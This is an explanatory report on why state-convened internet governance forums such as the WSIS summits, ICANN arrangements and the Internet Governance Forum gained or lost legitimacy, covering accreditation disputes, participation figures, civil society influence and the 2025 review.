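# Why state-convened internet governance forums gained or lost legitimacy, and what this implies for rival AI summits

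## What these forums are and how their legitimacy can be judged

Internet governance forums are international meetings about who should set the rules of the internet and what those rules should be. The United Nations held the World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Internet Governance Forum, which grew out of it, has met every year since 2006. Brazil hosted NETmundial in São Paulo in April 2014, and later that year the Chinese government opened the first World Internet Conference. These meetings differ in who may attend, who writes the text, what, if anything, the participants adopt, and how far governments, companies and campaigners accept them. Governments now face a similar choice of forums on artificial intelligence: the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance,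 and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Why governments asked for a say

"Internet governance" has a narrow meaning and a wide one. In the narrow sense, it is the upkeep of the names and numbers that computers use to find each other. Every connected machine needs a numeric address, and the domain name system matches those addresses to names that people can remember. This upkeep includes making sure that no two parties hold the same name.

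After the Geneva summit, the UN Secretary-General set up the Working Group on Internet Governance, a panel of 40 people from governments, business and civil society (campaigning and other non-profit groups). In 2005 it defined internet governance broadly, as the shared principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that governments, the private sector and civil society develop "in their respective roles" and "that shape the evolution and use of the Internet". It listed four areas, which together touch on the work of almost any ministry: infrastructure, including names and addresses; misuse, such as spam and cybercrime; issues that extend well beyond the internet, such as copyright and trade; and the needs of developing countries.

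The quarrel nevertheless began with names and numbers, and with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit body in California. Private internet interests formed ICANN in 1998, after the United States government offered to hand coordination of names and addresses to such a body. Until 2016 it worked under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. The sensitive point was the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .uk and .cn. When the operator of one of these domains wanted its entry changed, ICANN processed the request, a Commerce Department agency authorised it, and the American company Verisign made the change.

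In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, the agency's head, Strickling (2016), told the US Senate that this role was "limited and clerical in nature" because his staff only checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures. The Working Group on Internet Governance had put the same arrangement first on its list of problems, calling it "unilateral control by the United States Government". Both descriptions can be true, because an agency whose approval is required can also withhold it. A state on bad terms with Washington could object to that power even without an example of its use.

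Governments beyond China, Russia and Saudi Arabia shared the complaint. A United Nations summary of governments' positions records that in 2005 the European Union also wanted a "new co-operation model" for the internet's core resources. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries joined a resolution to widen the authority of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, over internet matters. The United States was in the minority that opposed it.

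ICANN also offended governments by limiting their formal power, an issue that had little to do with Washington. It gave them an advisory committee whose advice the board may reject, and it barred officials from voting seats on the board. The Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), a keynote speech by a scholar who favours ICANN's model, recalls the shock of seeing a California non-profit that seemed to be "run by anyone who showed up" make policy for the whole internet.

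Only one of these two grievances was settled. The American contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, and nineteen days later, according to a US report in the National Security Archive, the Commerce Department released Verisign from its duty to ask for authorisation. Strickling (2016), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at the Internet Governance Forum Opening Session*, said the United States now stood "on an equal footing with all other governments". But the United States had become equal by giving up its special authority, while other governments gained none. It had announced in 2014 that it would not accept any plan that passed its role to an intergovernmental body, so every government was now an adviser. Governments therefore kept arguing about their role after the contract ended. The UN uses the phrase "enhanced cooperation" for a process that would let governments carry out their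 part in internet policy as equals. In October 2025 the G77, the developing countries' negotiating group at the United Nations, still described that process as "unfinished business".

### Two ideas of who should decide

In a multilateral arrangement, governments run the process and only they make decisions. In a multistakeholder arrangement, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, in principle on a similar footing. Organisers usually sort participants into these categories, called stakeholder groups.

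The word "multistakeholder" came late to internet governance. The engineers who wrote the internet's standards represented only themselves, and ICANN's founders spoke of "privatization". According to the Internet Governance Project, the internet community adopted "multistakeholder" between 2002 and 2005, while defending ICANN at the World Summit. It borrowed the term from the UN summits of the 1990s, which had admitted civil society, and diplomats already accepted it.

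The best case for leaving decisions to governments rests on accountability and equality between states. Rules about speech, crime, privacy or tax bind everyone in a country, and in a democracy citizens can vote out the people who made them, which they cannot do with a company. The Just Net Coalition (2017), a civil society network, finds "excessive corporate influence and regulatory capture" in the present arrangements, and *The JNC Response to the NetMundial Outcome Document* rejects giving corporations equal status with citizens in decisions on public policy. Chad formally counts for as much as the United States in an intergovernmental meeting, whereas an open meeting favours participants who have enough staff, speak English and can afford to travel. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that during the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit, G77 members complained that governments and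 industry in the Global North increasingly shaped decisions that affected developing countries. Both arguments are less persuasive when made for unelected governments, and several of the states that have pressed hardest for control of the internet censor it at home.

Supporters of multistakeholder arrangements argue that the internet is a voluntary connection between many separate networks, so a rule that the networks' owners and operators think unworkable will probably fail, whoever has signed it. Names and addresses must also be unique worldwide, and the Internet Governance Project argues that fragmentation and conflict will result if 193 states each assert sovereignty over them. The Internet Governance Caucus, a civil society group at the World Summit, also made the democratic argument that internet governance could be legitimate only if every affected group had a chance to influence the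 outcome, and governments do not reliably speak for all the groups within their borders.

The most commonly cited example is the plan that ended American oversight of ICANN. Strickling told senators that, over two years, hundreds of participants held more than 600 meetings and calls on the plan and exchanged more than 33,000 messages. He was defending it at a hearing called to question it. His figures are good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of broad participation. The process also cost millions of dollars in legal fees, and few people can spend two years working on ICANN's bylaws.

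The strength of the case for multistakeholder governance depends on the subject. It is strong for the coordination of names and numbers, because the task is narrow, the necessary expertise is rare and the system works. It is far weaker for the moderation of social media, digital currencies or legal liability for AI. Even the Internet Governance Project, which favours self-government by the internet community, concedes that the existing internet bodies cannot take on such questions. The case also depends on how much say participants get from the convenor, meaning the government or body that calls a forum and issues the invitations. A convenor can invite many participants and still decide alone. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, complained that people had stretched the term "multistakeholder" to cover processes with little real inclusion,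 some of which were only cover for companies regulating themselves or for governments wanting approval. Diplomats have accepted this ambiguity since the Tunis summit, where they agreed on the phrase "in their respective roles", which each side can interpret differently.

### Legitimacy as a belief

Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, define legitimacy as the belief that a governor "has a right to rule and exercises it appropriately". Most of the forums in this report do not rule anyone, so here a forum has legitimacy when the people it addresses believe that it has the right to deal with its subject and that its results deserve respect. People can hold this belief while disagreeing with a particular decision. A ministry that regards a forum as legitimate may dislike this year's text and still send a delegation next year, and may follow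 a recommendation it argued against.

A foreign ministry, a network engineer and a human rights campaigner may disagree about whether a conference is legitimate, so calling a forum legitimate means little without saying who believes it is.

People can believe a forum is legitimate when it does not deserve that belief. They may trust a body that treats them unfairly, and they may ignore or distrust a fair one because they have never heard of it or because their government has told them to. For example, Jongen and Scholte (2022) surveyed ICANN's participants and found no link between how unequal they thought power was there and how legitimate they thought the body was. A historian can establish what people believed from their words and conduct, but showing that they were right takes a moral argument, for instance about whether a government that jails its critics should have the same voice as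 one that does not. Readers who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

Researchers trace the belief that a body is legitimate to three sources, which *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* calls purpose, procedure and performance. Purpose is what a body is for. When the Working Group on Internet Governance proposed a new forum in 2005, it argued that there was no global place where all interested parties could discuss internet policy, and people who agreed had a reason to accept a forum that filled the gap. Procedure covers who takes part, how open the proceedings are and how decisions are made. Performance is what the body achieves. The Digital Solidarity Fund, a voluntary fund that came out of the World Summit to help poorer countries get online, was defunct by 2009, and fair procedures could not have made up for that.

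The ICANN study found that many, but not all, of these characteristics were associated with participants' beliefs about its legitimacy, and that people's personal and social circumstances also mattered. Good design therefore has limits. A convenor can open participation, share the drafting and publish every comment, and still fail to win over a government whose opinion depends on its relations with the convenor's own government.

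### Four features of a forum's design

Within that limit, the convenor largely decides a forum's membership, agenda control, multistakeholder design and output. The first three shape its procedure, and outsiders first judge its performance by its output.

**Membership** covers who may attend and in what capacity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, deals with internet policy but does not admit every country. The Working Group on Internet Governance gave this as one reason why developing countries had nowhere to discuss the subject. Official meetings admit non-governmental organisations through a procedure called accreditation.

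**Agenda control** is the power to decide what participants discuss, in what order, and who drafts the text. In the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit, the ambassadors of Albania and Kenya led the negotiations and kept digital taxation, internet shutdowns, online censorship and other contentious subjects away from the centre of the talks. *WSIS+20*, a CircleID essay on the review, praises them for this because a bolder agenda would, it argues, have wrecked the process, though a campaigner against shutdowns might disagree.

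**Multistakeholder design** is the role given to participants other than governments, which can range from watching the proceedings to sharing in the decision. In the 2025 review, anyone could comment on the early drafts, and one draft drew more than 100 written comments. Governments then negotiated the final text alone. Even the stakeholder sounding board, which was supposed to link the two parts of the process, could not attend the negotiations as a silent observer. The roles are reversed at ICANN, where governments advise and a board on which they have no vote decides.

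**Output** is what the meeting produces. A negotiated outcome is a text whose wording participants bargain over and then adopt. A chair's summary is a text that those who ran the meeting issue on their own authority. Some meetings proceed by rough consensus, in which the chair finds that objectors have been heard and that support is broad enough to go on without a vote or unanimity. Negotiation can leave much of a text unsettled until late in the process. In the 2025 review, most of the text's 127 paragraphs were still in brackets, which mark disputed wording, six days before adoption. A chair can write a summary in an evening and say much more in it, but no government has to support what it says.

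### Reading the signs

Surveys of a forum's legitimacy, like those done for ICANN, are rare, so the evidence comes mostly from how participants and others behave. Seven signs recur: the number of countries that attend, the rank of their delegates, the mix of stakeholder groups, whether participants return in later years, the endorsements and objections they put on record, whether anyone later cites the forum's text, and whether somebody founds a rival. Each can occur for reasons unrelated to legitimacy. They are the strongest evidence when several agree and when participants had to give something up to act as they did.

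Attendance is the sign of legitimacy that a convenor can most easily buy. Paying for flights and hotels will bring delegates from many countries, as will holding a trade fair next door where visiting ministers can sign contracts. Paid travel does not always make attendance misleading, however. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending on participants from under-represented regions may have helped to win their real confidence. Absence can also mislead, because the Working Group on Internet Governance listed cost and distant venues among the barriers to taking part, and a small state may stay away only because of its travel budget.

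Delegates' rank has the same weakness as a measure of legitimacy. A president may attend because he takes the forum seriously or because he wants a private meeting with the host. A government may send a junior official out of indifference, or because that official is the ministry's only expert on domain names.

A forum's mix of stakeholder groups can look balanced even when its participants represent hardly anyone. CircleID's *The Missing Constitutional Question in Multistakeholder Internet Governance* states, "Participation can be genuine without being representative." For example, a business association close to the host government and a foundation that depends on that government's grants would count as two different stakeholder groups.

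Repeat attendance is harder for organizers to arrange than first-time attendance, because the novelty has worn off and the travel funding has often ended. Delegations still return, though, out of habit or to stop rivals from writing the text without them. The United States voted against the resolution that prepared the 2025 review but still took part in the negotiations.

Endorsements should be read alongside the speeches. The General Assembly adopted the WSIS+20 outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025, as the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* records. But the United States, the G77 and China, Russia, India, Iran and others made clear, then or earlier, what they disliked in it, and the essay in CircleID describes them as "equally unhappy". No state objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, so the result was neither the unanimous endorsement that the adoption alone suggests nor the failure that the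 statements alone suggest.

Objections do not always signal decline. *Global Legitimacy Crises*, by Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, examined challenges to 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020 and found that an organisation more often than not came out of a legitimacy crisis stronger. However, its cases include the World Trade Organization and the European Union, which have treaties, staff and budgets to sustain them through a crisis, and an annual conference has fewer such resources. A refusal to take part is easier to interpret than an objection. According to an LSE blog post, the NETmundial Initiative tried to build a standing body on the success of the São Paulo meeting, but both the Internet Society, a leading organisation in the technical community, and the Just Net Coalition, a critic of corporate influence, stayed out.

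Later citation is a better sign of legitimacy than most, because it comes long after the event, when guests no longer need to be polite to their hosts. But governments may also cite a document simply because reusing accepted wording avoids a new argument. Much of what the 2025 outcome contains on human rights and AI repeats or refers to earlier documents. It also mentions guidelines on good multistakeholder practice written in São Paulo in 2024, although the governments that agreed to mention them had just excluded everyone else from the room.

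Governments may found a rival forum because they have lost confidence in the existing one, but they also do so for prestige, for influence over their neighbours, or because a subject has outgrown the old meeting. A rival can also be a sign that the existing body matters, since few governments would take the trouble to compete with one that did not. Many states used the World Summit to attack ICANN because ICANN already held authority over something they wanted.

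## The World Summit on the Information Society, 2003 to 2005

Few governments expected a fight over ICANN when they agreed to hold this summit. *The Impact of Participation* (Dany, 2006), a study of the Geneva phase, found that internet governance was hardly debated at the outset. The ITU's secretary-general had proposed a meeting about the "information society", a loose phrase that came to cover internet regulation, a right to communicate and the use of technology against poverty. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly welcomed the plan and asked the ITU to take the lead in running the summit's secretariat. According to the ITU's *Draft Interim Report of the Third Meeting of the Preparatory Committee* (2005), the Assembly left the agenda, the final texts and the rules for non-government participation to a Preparatory Committee open to every member state. The summit met twice, which ICANNWiki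 describes as a novelty for the UN, because Switzerland and Tunisia had both offered to host it.

The ITU had little formal control over what governments discussed. Under the ITU's *Rules of Procedure of the Preparatory Committee* (2002), its secretary-general circulated a provisional agenda at least four weeks before each session, but the committee adopted an agenda when it met.

The committee first met in Geneva in July 2002 and dealt mostly with procedure. Regional conferences in Bamako, Bucharest, Tokyo, Bávaro in the Dominican Republic, and Beirut collected positions between May 2002 and February 2003. Serious drafting began at the second Geneva session that February, continued in Paris in July, and was unfinished when the third session ended in September. Negotiators met again in November, on 5 and 6 December, and on 9 December, the day before the summit opened. On 12 December 2003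 governments adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action, neither of which is binding. Governments were most divided over who should run the internet's core resources, and on that question they agreed only to keep talking until the Tunis meeting.

### Who could get in, and who could keep others out

The committee had the participation rules written by a subcommittee that met without observers, according to the ITU's report of the July 2002 session. The resulting *Arrangements for participation* gave all accredited NGOs and companies observer status. They could attend public meetings, submit papers, and speak if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting agreed. They could not vote or attend the working groups where governments did the drafting.

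The ITU's *Arrangements for accreditation* treated NGOs with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council, a standing permission to attend UN meetings, as accredited once they registered. The same applied to companies and other bodies that belonged to the ITU. Everyone else had to apply at least six weeks before a preparatory session, or more than four months before the summit. The secretariat judged whether an applicant was competent and its work relevant, and sent its recommendations to member states two weeks before the session. The preparatory committee made the decision. If the secretariat did not recommend an applicant, it had to make its reasons available to the committee. Accreditation normally covered all later sessions and both summits.

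No state had a formal veto, but Dany notes that any state could delay an applicant's accreditation or have it overturned by asking for more information. This power was tested in the case of Human Rights in China, a campaign group based in New York that applied in August 2003. Its director, Sharon Hom, said in the Mail & Guardian's *Chinese organisation denied accreditation suspects govt interference* (2003) that the secretariat first told her the application was complete and later that it had gone to China for review. She learned of the refusal from other NGOs, who noticed that the group was missing from the list. Dany attributes the refusal to a requirement that NGOs have legal status in their country of origin, which the Chinese government would not have granted this group.

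The group sought accreditation again for the Tunis phase. At the committee's September 2005 meeting, the United States asked why the group was not on the recommended list, and the secretariat answered that its file was incomplete. According to *China blocks open discussion at WSIS with procedural maneuvering*, by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), to which the group belongs, the missing item was the names of anonymous donors. The group had supplied an auditor's letter confirming that it took no money directly from governments. The United States then proposed accrediting it anyway. China moved that the committee should not consider any NGO that was not on the secretariat's list, and won a roll-call vote by 52 to 35, with 35 abstentions.

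The federation concluded that a single country could control who was heard, but China needed a majority and found one, largely among developing countries that also sided with it on other questions of state authority. Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa voted with China, while Japan, South Korea and New Zealand abstained, and 30 of the 35 votes against came from Europe. The motion also affected other groups, because any organisation that the secretariat left off its list now had no route to a hearing. An incomplete file was enough to exclude it, and governments could avoid voting on the organisation itself.

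Hom argued that exclusions of this kind would "undermine the legitimacy of both the process and the outcome". She also said that the only Chinese organisation accredited for Geneva reported to the government, so the civil society total could include groups that were not independent of a state. The secretariat also barred the press freedom group Reporters Sans Frontières. *Reporters sans frontieres banned from WSIS*, published by the European digital rights network EDRi, traces that ban to a protest against Libya's chairing of the UN Human Rights Commission, after which the UN suspended the group from all its meetings for a year.

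Hom and her colleagues got around these barriers in 2003 by entering the Geneva summit on the accreditation of affiliated NGOs. In its notice *Registration for the Summit and Fellowships Now Open*, the women's organisation Isis International told groups that had missed the deadline that they could register under an accredited group if it agreed.

Access to the negotiations also widened in practice. In February 2003 delegates approved a Civil Society Bureau to deal with the governments' own steering group. Capdevila (2003) reported in *Civil Society Wins a Place at WSIS Table* that NGOs would now take part "on equal footing" with governments. This overstated the change, since NGOs still had no vote and the bureau handled only organisational matters. Some campaigners feared the bureau would create a hierarchy among them and objected to how it had been set up.

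A bigger change came at the Paris session in July, when working groups began to let observers in. According to Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar who took part and whose account Dany draws on, this was because diplomats were struggling with technical detail that some of the campaigners understood. In September the group negotiating on internet governance gave observers five minutes at the start of each session. When some of them began reporting from the room over the internet, the diplomats put them out again, and delegates who disagreed briefed them outside. Switzerland and Denmark went further and placed campaigners and business advisers in their own national delegations.

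Observers thus gained wider access because diplomats needed help and a few governments were supportive, and they could lose it within a day. By the Tunis phase, observers at least had a regular allowance of about 45 minutes in every six hours of subcommittee meetings.

### Counting the participants

Civil society's presence grew at each stage of the Geneva phase. The first four rows below are Dany's figures, and the last two are the ITU's official counts without journalists or guests.

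| Meeting | Governments | Civil society | International organisations | Business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preparatory session, July 2002 | 607 (66%) | 223 (24%) | 56 (6%) | 34 (4%) | 920 |
| Second session, February 2003 | 910 (59%) | 394 (25%) | 186 (12%) | 60 (4%) | 1,550 |
| Third session, September 2003 | 889 (54%) | 537 (32%) | 164 (10%) | 68 (4%) | 1,658 |
| Geneva summit, December 2003 | 3,759 (42%) | 3,425 (39%) | 1,157 (13%) | 525 (6%) | 8,866 |
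| Geneva summit, official count | 4,590 (48%) | 3,310 (34%) | 1,192 (12%) | 514 (5%) | 9,606 |
| Tunis summit, official count | 5,857 (32%) | 6,241 (34%) | 1,508 (8%) | 4,816 (26%) | 18,422 |

Dany's totals are lower than the official ones, and most of the difference can be explained. For the first preparatory session, she counted 920 people and the ITU counted 969. Their figures for governments, civil society and business are identical. The ITU lists 110 people from international bodies: 54 from UN bodies, 21 from UN specialised agencies and 35 from other intergovernmental organisations. Dany's figure of 56 is the sum of the last two, so she appears to have left out the UN bodies. Including them lowers the governments' share from 66% to about 62%. A United Nations (2002) report gives a total of 909, which is probably a slip for 969. The groups in both the UN report and the ITU's list add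 up to 974, more than 969, because some people represented more than one organisation.

The ITU's *Summit Newsroom* puts attendance at the Geneva summit at 11,047, including 970 journalists and 471 guests, whom Dany does not count. Without them the official total is 9,606. Dany's total is still 740 lower, mainly because she counts 831 fewer government delegates. Neither source explains this difference. She used a participant list dated January 2004, whereas the newsroom's figures date from the summit's last day. Her remark that civil society almost matched governments in number fits her own figures better than the official ones. Hers give 91 civil society participants for every 100 government delegates, and the official ones give 72.

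By the ITU's count, civil society participants outnumbered government ones at Tunis, and business participation had grown roughly ninefold. But earlier UN summits had also drawn large numbers of campaigners. Dany points out that 2,400 civil society representatives were accredited to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and that 17,000 people attended the parallel NGO forum.

### What happened to civil society's proposals

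Dany asked whether this participation made the summit more democratic. She started from theories of deliberative democracy, which hold that a decision is legitimate when the people it affects can argue about it and the decision-makers answer their arguments. She took four criteria from earlier work by Nanz and Steffek: access to the negotiations, transparency about documents and proceedings, inclusion of people who would otherwise be absent, and responsiveness, which is whether the texts took account of civil society's arguments. She gave responsiveness the most weight, because observers can attend every meeting without changing anything.

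She found that access was good in practice, despite the rules, and that transparency was also good. The ITU put drafts, speeches and contributions online and recorded the later meetings, but its deadlines could still be too short for people to respond. Before the November session, the committee's president, Adama Samassékou of Mali, circulated an informal draft for comment in English and French but not in Spanish, with so little time to reply that Latin American groups could not organise a response.

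The summit did worse on inclusion. Most civil society participants came from Europe, and about a third were women. Apart from the regional conferences, the preparatory meetings took place in Europe, which made travel expensive for groups from poorer countries. Small delegations could not cover simultaneous events. The ITU offered some fellowships, but Dany judged them insufficient.

To test responsiveness, she compared 111 written contributions from civil society with 15 successive versions of the two official documents from February to December 2003. She also interviewed several participants. She concentrated on three heavily contested issues, internet governance, intellectual property and communication rights, and looked for where civil society's demands entered the text, changed or disappeared.

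Most civil society groups wanted power over the internet spread among many bodies, with governments having no greater role than anyone else. The drafts increasingly favoured governments. The text from the Beirut conference in February 2003 assigned responsibility for domain names to a "suitable international organization". Later that month negotiators added "intergovernmental" in brackets, which made the ITU a possible replacement for ICANN. In September they listed five ways to coordinate public policy on the internet, and civil society groups protested that none mentioned them. The final declaration acknowledges civil society's "important role on Internet matters, especially at community level", but describes policy authority over the internet as the sovereign right of states.

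Civil society won more on intellectual property, but then lost much of it. Most groups wanted support for free and open-source software and for open access to scientific papers, although unions of authors and publishers defended the existing rules. In the summer of 2003 negotiators copied whole sentences from a civil society working group on scientific information, including a proposal for a worldwide portal to open access journals, and a September draft encouraged open-source strategies. By November negotiators had reduced the passage on software to a neutral list of options and removed open access. The working group's chair blamed part of this on a diplomat who had mistaken a paragraph circled in red for one to delete. Negotiators restored open access in a weaker form before the summit, but they did not restore a line about protecting indigenous knowledge that had been in the text from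 March to August. Campaigners did succeed in removing a sentence saying that governments should maintain the existing balance of intellectual property rules.

The right to communicate lasted the shortest time. Its supporters disagreed about whether it was a new human right or a name for several existing ones, such as free expression and access to information. In July Brazil proposed recognising it as a fundamental right, and the clause entered the draft but was gone by September. The final declaration calls communication "a basic human need", wording that Dany traces to civil society.

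Dany concluded that civil society had most influence early, while governments were still forming their positions, and that it lost much of what it had gained as the summit approached and states looked for the minimum that all could accept. On internet governance, however, the main powers were deadlocked from the beginning, and civil society's standing improved over time because someone had to help break the deadlock. She also suggested that civil society did better when it was united, and that governments' preferences mattered more than the quality of anyone's argument, even where the final text matched a civil society demand.

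Her evidence for the early gains and later losses is strong because she could quote the same paragraph at successive dates. Her explanation is less certain, as she acknowledges, because a matching phrase does not prove who caused it. She also tracked only civil society's proposals in this detail. Long drafts lose specific proposals of every kind as a deadline approaches, and Brazil's clause disappeared even though a government had proposed it. Observer status may therefore explain less of the loss than not being one of the few states that could block the text.

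### Why civil society wrote its own declaration

On 14 November 2003, the last day of the additional November session, civil society groups held a press conference to announce what Isis International (2003) called their "partial withdrawal", and published a list of benchmarks by which to judge the summit. According to Dany, many of them felt that governments were using their presence to lend approval to texts the groups could not influence. The disagreement went beyond neglected drafting suggestions, since one benchmark was that governments should have no greater role in internet governance than any other group, which a summit of governments was unlikely to accept.

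Civil society groups stopped working on the official drafts and on 8 December 2003 issued their own declaration, *Shaping Information Societies for Human Needs*. They asked for communication rights, defined as existing human rights together with access to the means of communication, and for authority over the root servers to be transferred to a "global multistakeholder entity" once that could happen safely. They also called on the countries hosting later meetings to respect free expression and association, which the news agency IPS interpreted as a reference to Tunisia.

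Civil society groups rejected the summit only in part. They accepted it as a proper place to discuss the subject but refused to endorse its result. They still came to Geneva in their thousands, and Renate Bloem, head of the main association of NGOs with UN status, told IPS that she was proud of what they had done there.

### The working group and the dispute over Tunisia

In the Plan of Action, governments had asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up the Working Group on Internet Governance. The group was to propose a working definition of internet governance, identify the policy issues, develop a common understanding of what governments, companies, civil society and international bodies should each do, and report in time for the Tunis summit. Annan launched it in November 2004. The United States government was not a member. Dany records that the group's civil society members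 gave favourable early accounts of its openness.

Civil society had asked for a process like the working group, but Dany does not attribute the group's creation to that lobbying. During the Geneva phase, the United States and the European Union had backed a reformed ICANN, while China, Brazil, South Africa and others wanted the ITU in charge. Neither side would compromise, and a working group let them postpone the decision. It was also the only part of the summit process whose rules gave both campaigners and diplomats membership.

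The group's report, which proposed a new forum, became one of the sources for the Tunis text. In September 2005 Masood Khan, Pakistan's ambassador, chaired the negotiations on the internet chapter. After 14 meetings, delegates had agreed on 23 paragraphs and left another 14 open or partly in brackets. They had not finished the sections on follow-up and future arrangements, which included the question of ICANN's oversight. Nine governments or groups of governments submitted their own papers, and the committee suspended its session until shortly before the summit.

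By then the choice of host was itself in dispute. Capdevila (2005), in *Human Rights at the Information Society Summit*, reported that Tunisian and international campaigners were using the September session to protest against abuses by the Tunisian authorities. On the session's last day, Canada spoke for 37 governments, including the United States and all 25 members of the European Union. They said they expected Tunisia to uphold free expression and guarantee NGOs unhindered participation, so that this would be "a Summit in Tunisia, not a Summit on Tunisia". Tunisia replied that it had signed a detailed host agreement placing the summit under UN rules, and that it had expected support. Cuba, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Ghana, which spoke for the African countries, thanked Tunisia for its generosity.

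The quarrel did not reduce attendance. According to the ITU's *WSIS+10*, more than 19,000 people from 174 countries, including nearly 50 heads of state or government and vice-presidents, attended the Tunis summit and its related events, compared with more than 11,000 people from 175 countries in Geneva. The turnout could reflect confidence in the host, but it could equally reflect a wish not to leave the final decision on ICANN to others.

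### The Tunis bargain over ICANN

The summit's final text, the Tunis Agenda for the Information Society, is dated 15 November 2005, the day before the summit opened. ICANN kept its structure, and the United States kept its authority over the root. Critics of the United States received the Internet Governance Forum, where all stakeholder groups could hold discussions but not make decisions, and a commitment to "enhanced cooperation" among governments as equals. Because governments did not define enhanced cooperation, the critics could regard it as the start of intergovernmental control while the United States went on as before. Ten years later, the UN General Assembly asked for a working group to recommend how to implement it.

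Klein (2005), in *Assessment of WSIS Outcomes for Internet Governance*, called the summit's outcomes "rather surprising" and argued that they strengthened ICANN's claim to legitimacy. Klein, a public policy scholar at Georgia Tech, was a critic of ICANN, which he called "a sort of Frankenstein organization". He argued that before the summit it had little claim to exercise public power, because Congress had never formally delegated any to it and it had cancelled its global elections before completing them. American oversight of ICANN rested on American assertion alone. The world's governments then spent four years examining this arrangement and collectively left it unchanged, so any government that later attacked ICANN would be attacking something it had itself reviewed. Klein did not call this an endorsement, since the summit's text does not mention ICANN by name.

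Klein published this five days after the summit closed, and it describes the argument that ICANN's defenders had gained better than it describes what governments believed. The states that had wanted a change failed to get it from the only government that could grant it, rather than deciding against it. A deadlock that left the existing arrangement in place is poor evidence that they consented to it. Many of them backed a wider role for the ITU at Dubai in 2012, which supports this reading. Klein himself expected some of the dissatisfied to abandon diplomacy and build technical alternatives to the single root.

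He also noticed that civil society had lost. It had a weak position inside ICANN, where business had far more influence, and its best opportunity was now a forum that governments and companies might ignore.

### The review of 2025

Governments left the bargain in place at the 20-year review. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025, A/RES/80/173), they repeated the 2005 definition of internet governance, including the phrase "in their respective roles". They said that governance must remain multistakeholder and should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". They recalled the working group on that subject but added nothing to its work. The governments also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and asked for another review in 2035.

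Governments came closest to reopening the argument when they discussed a proposal for a governmental segment within the forum. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, an account from a civil society project, reports that some states wanted the segment as a way to deliver enhanced cooperation, while others thought it would weaken the forum's multistakeholder character. Governments agreed to ask the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The G77 later regretted that the proposal had been weakened.

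The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, and states then objected in the usual UN way. A state that does not want to force a vote can let a text pass and then dissociate itself from parts of it, declaring that it does not accept them, or enter reservations, which record its disagreement. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) shows how many states did so. The United States objected to "setting a standard that legitimizes international governance of the Internet". It opposed references to the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy, and to a new scientific panel on AI, and it dismissed a planned AI fellowship for officials as bureaucracy. It also rejected passages on disinformation, climate change and gender, and defended economic sanctions.

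Iraq, speaking for the G77, made the opposite complaint. It regretted that the text left out "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states share a duty but richer ones should do more, and it wanted firmer language on finance, disinformation and how sanctions harm access to technology. India called the omission a dangerous precedent but joined the consensus because it saw some limited gains for poorer countries.

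Most of the other objections concerned subjects peripheral to internet governance. Saudi Arabia and Iran rejected wording on sexual and reproductive health, Nigeria said it would interpret such wording according to its own laws, and Argentina distanced itself from the UN's 2030 development goals. Russia refused to be bound by passages on "information integrity", Ukraine defended sanctions, and Israel dissociated itself from a reference to territories under foreign occupation. The most direct objection about the internet itself came from Iran, whose delegate said that governments were treating the forum as a substitute for enhanced cooperation, which remained undefined and unimplemented. No speaker objected specifically to the forum's permanent status.

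India, Israel, Iran and the G77, which agreed on little else, all said that the final stage of the negotiations had lacked transparency. Israel added that reaching consensus in this way had not built trust among member states or between them and the UN secretariat.

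## The Internet Governance Forum since 2006

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) still works under the terms that governments agreed in November 2005. In the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene "a new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" and gave the forum twelve tasks. The tasks included discussing public policy on the internet, including domain names and IP addresses, whose management had divided the summit, and taking up questions that no existing body covered. The forum was also to spread good practice, advise on how to make internet access cheaper in developing countries, help people from those countries take part in internet governance, and publish its proceedings.

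Governments also limited the forum's role. It has no oversight powers, does not replace any existing organisation and has no part in running the internet. They called it "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding". A few paragraphs earlier in the Tunis Agenda, they had required it to be "multilateral, multi-stakeholder, democratic and transparent", which promised both a meeting run by governments and one run jointly by governments and others. According to BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide*, the limits were part of the original design, because negotiators had kept the idea of a forum separate from proposals for oversight bodies.

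The forum negotiates nothing, although its mandate allows more. One of its twelve tasks is to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Recommendations bind nobody, so participants could have adopted some every year without exceeding the mandate. The organisers have instead kept the forum to discussion, and they publish session reports and summaries on their own authority.

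### Who runs it

The Secretary-General convenes the forum, and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs houses its secretariat. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group plans the programme. In 2023 it had 40 members besides its chair and co-chair. More than half came from the Global South, according to *Net Effects*, a study for the UK government (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024). Governments, companies, civil society and the technical community nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General chooses the members, who are appointed for a year at a time and usually serve no more than three years.

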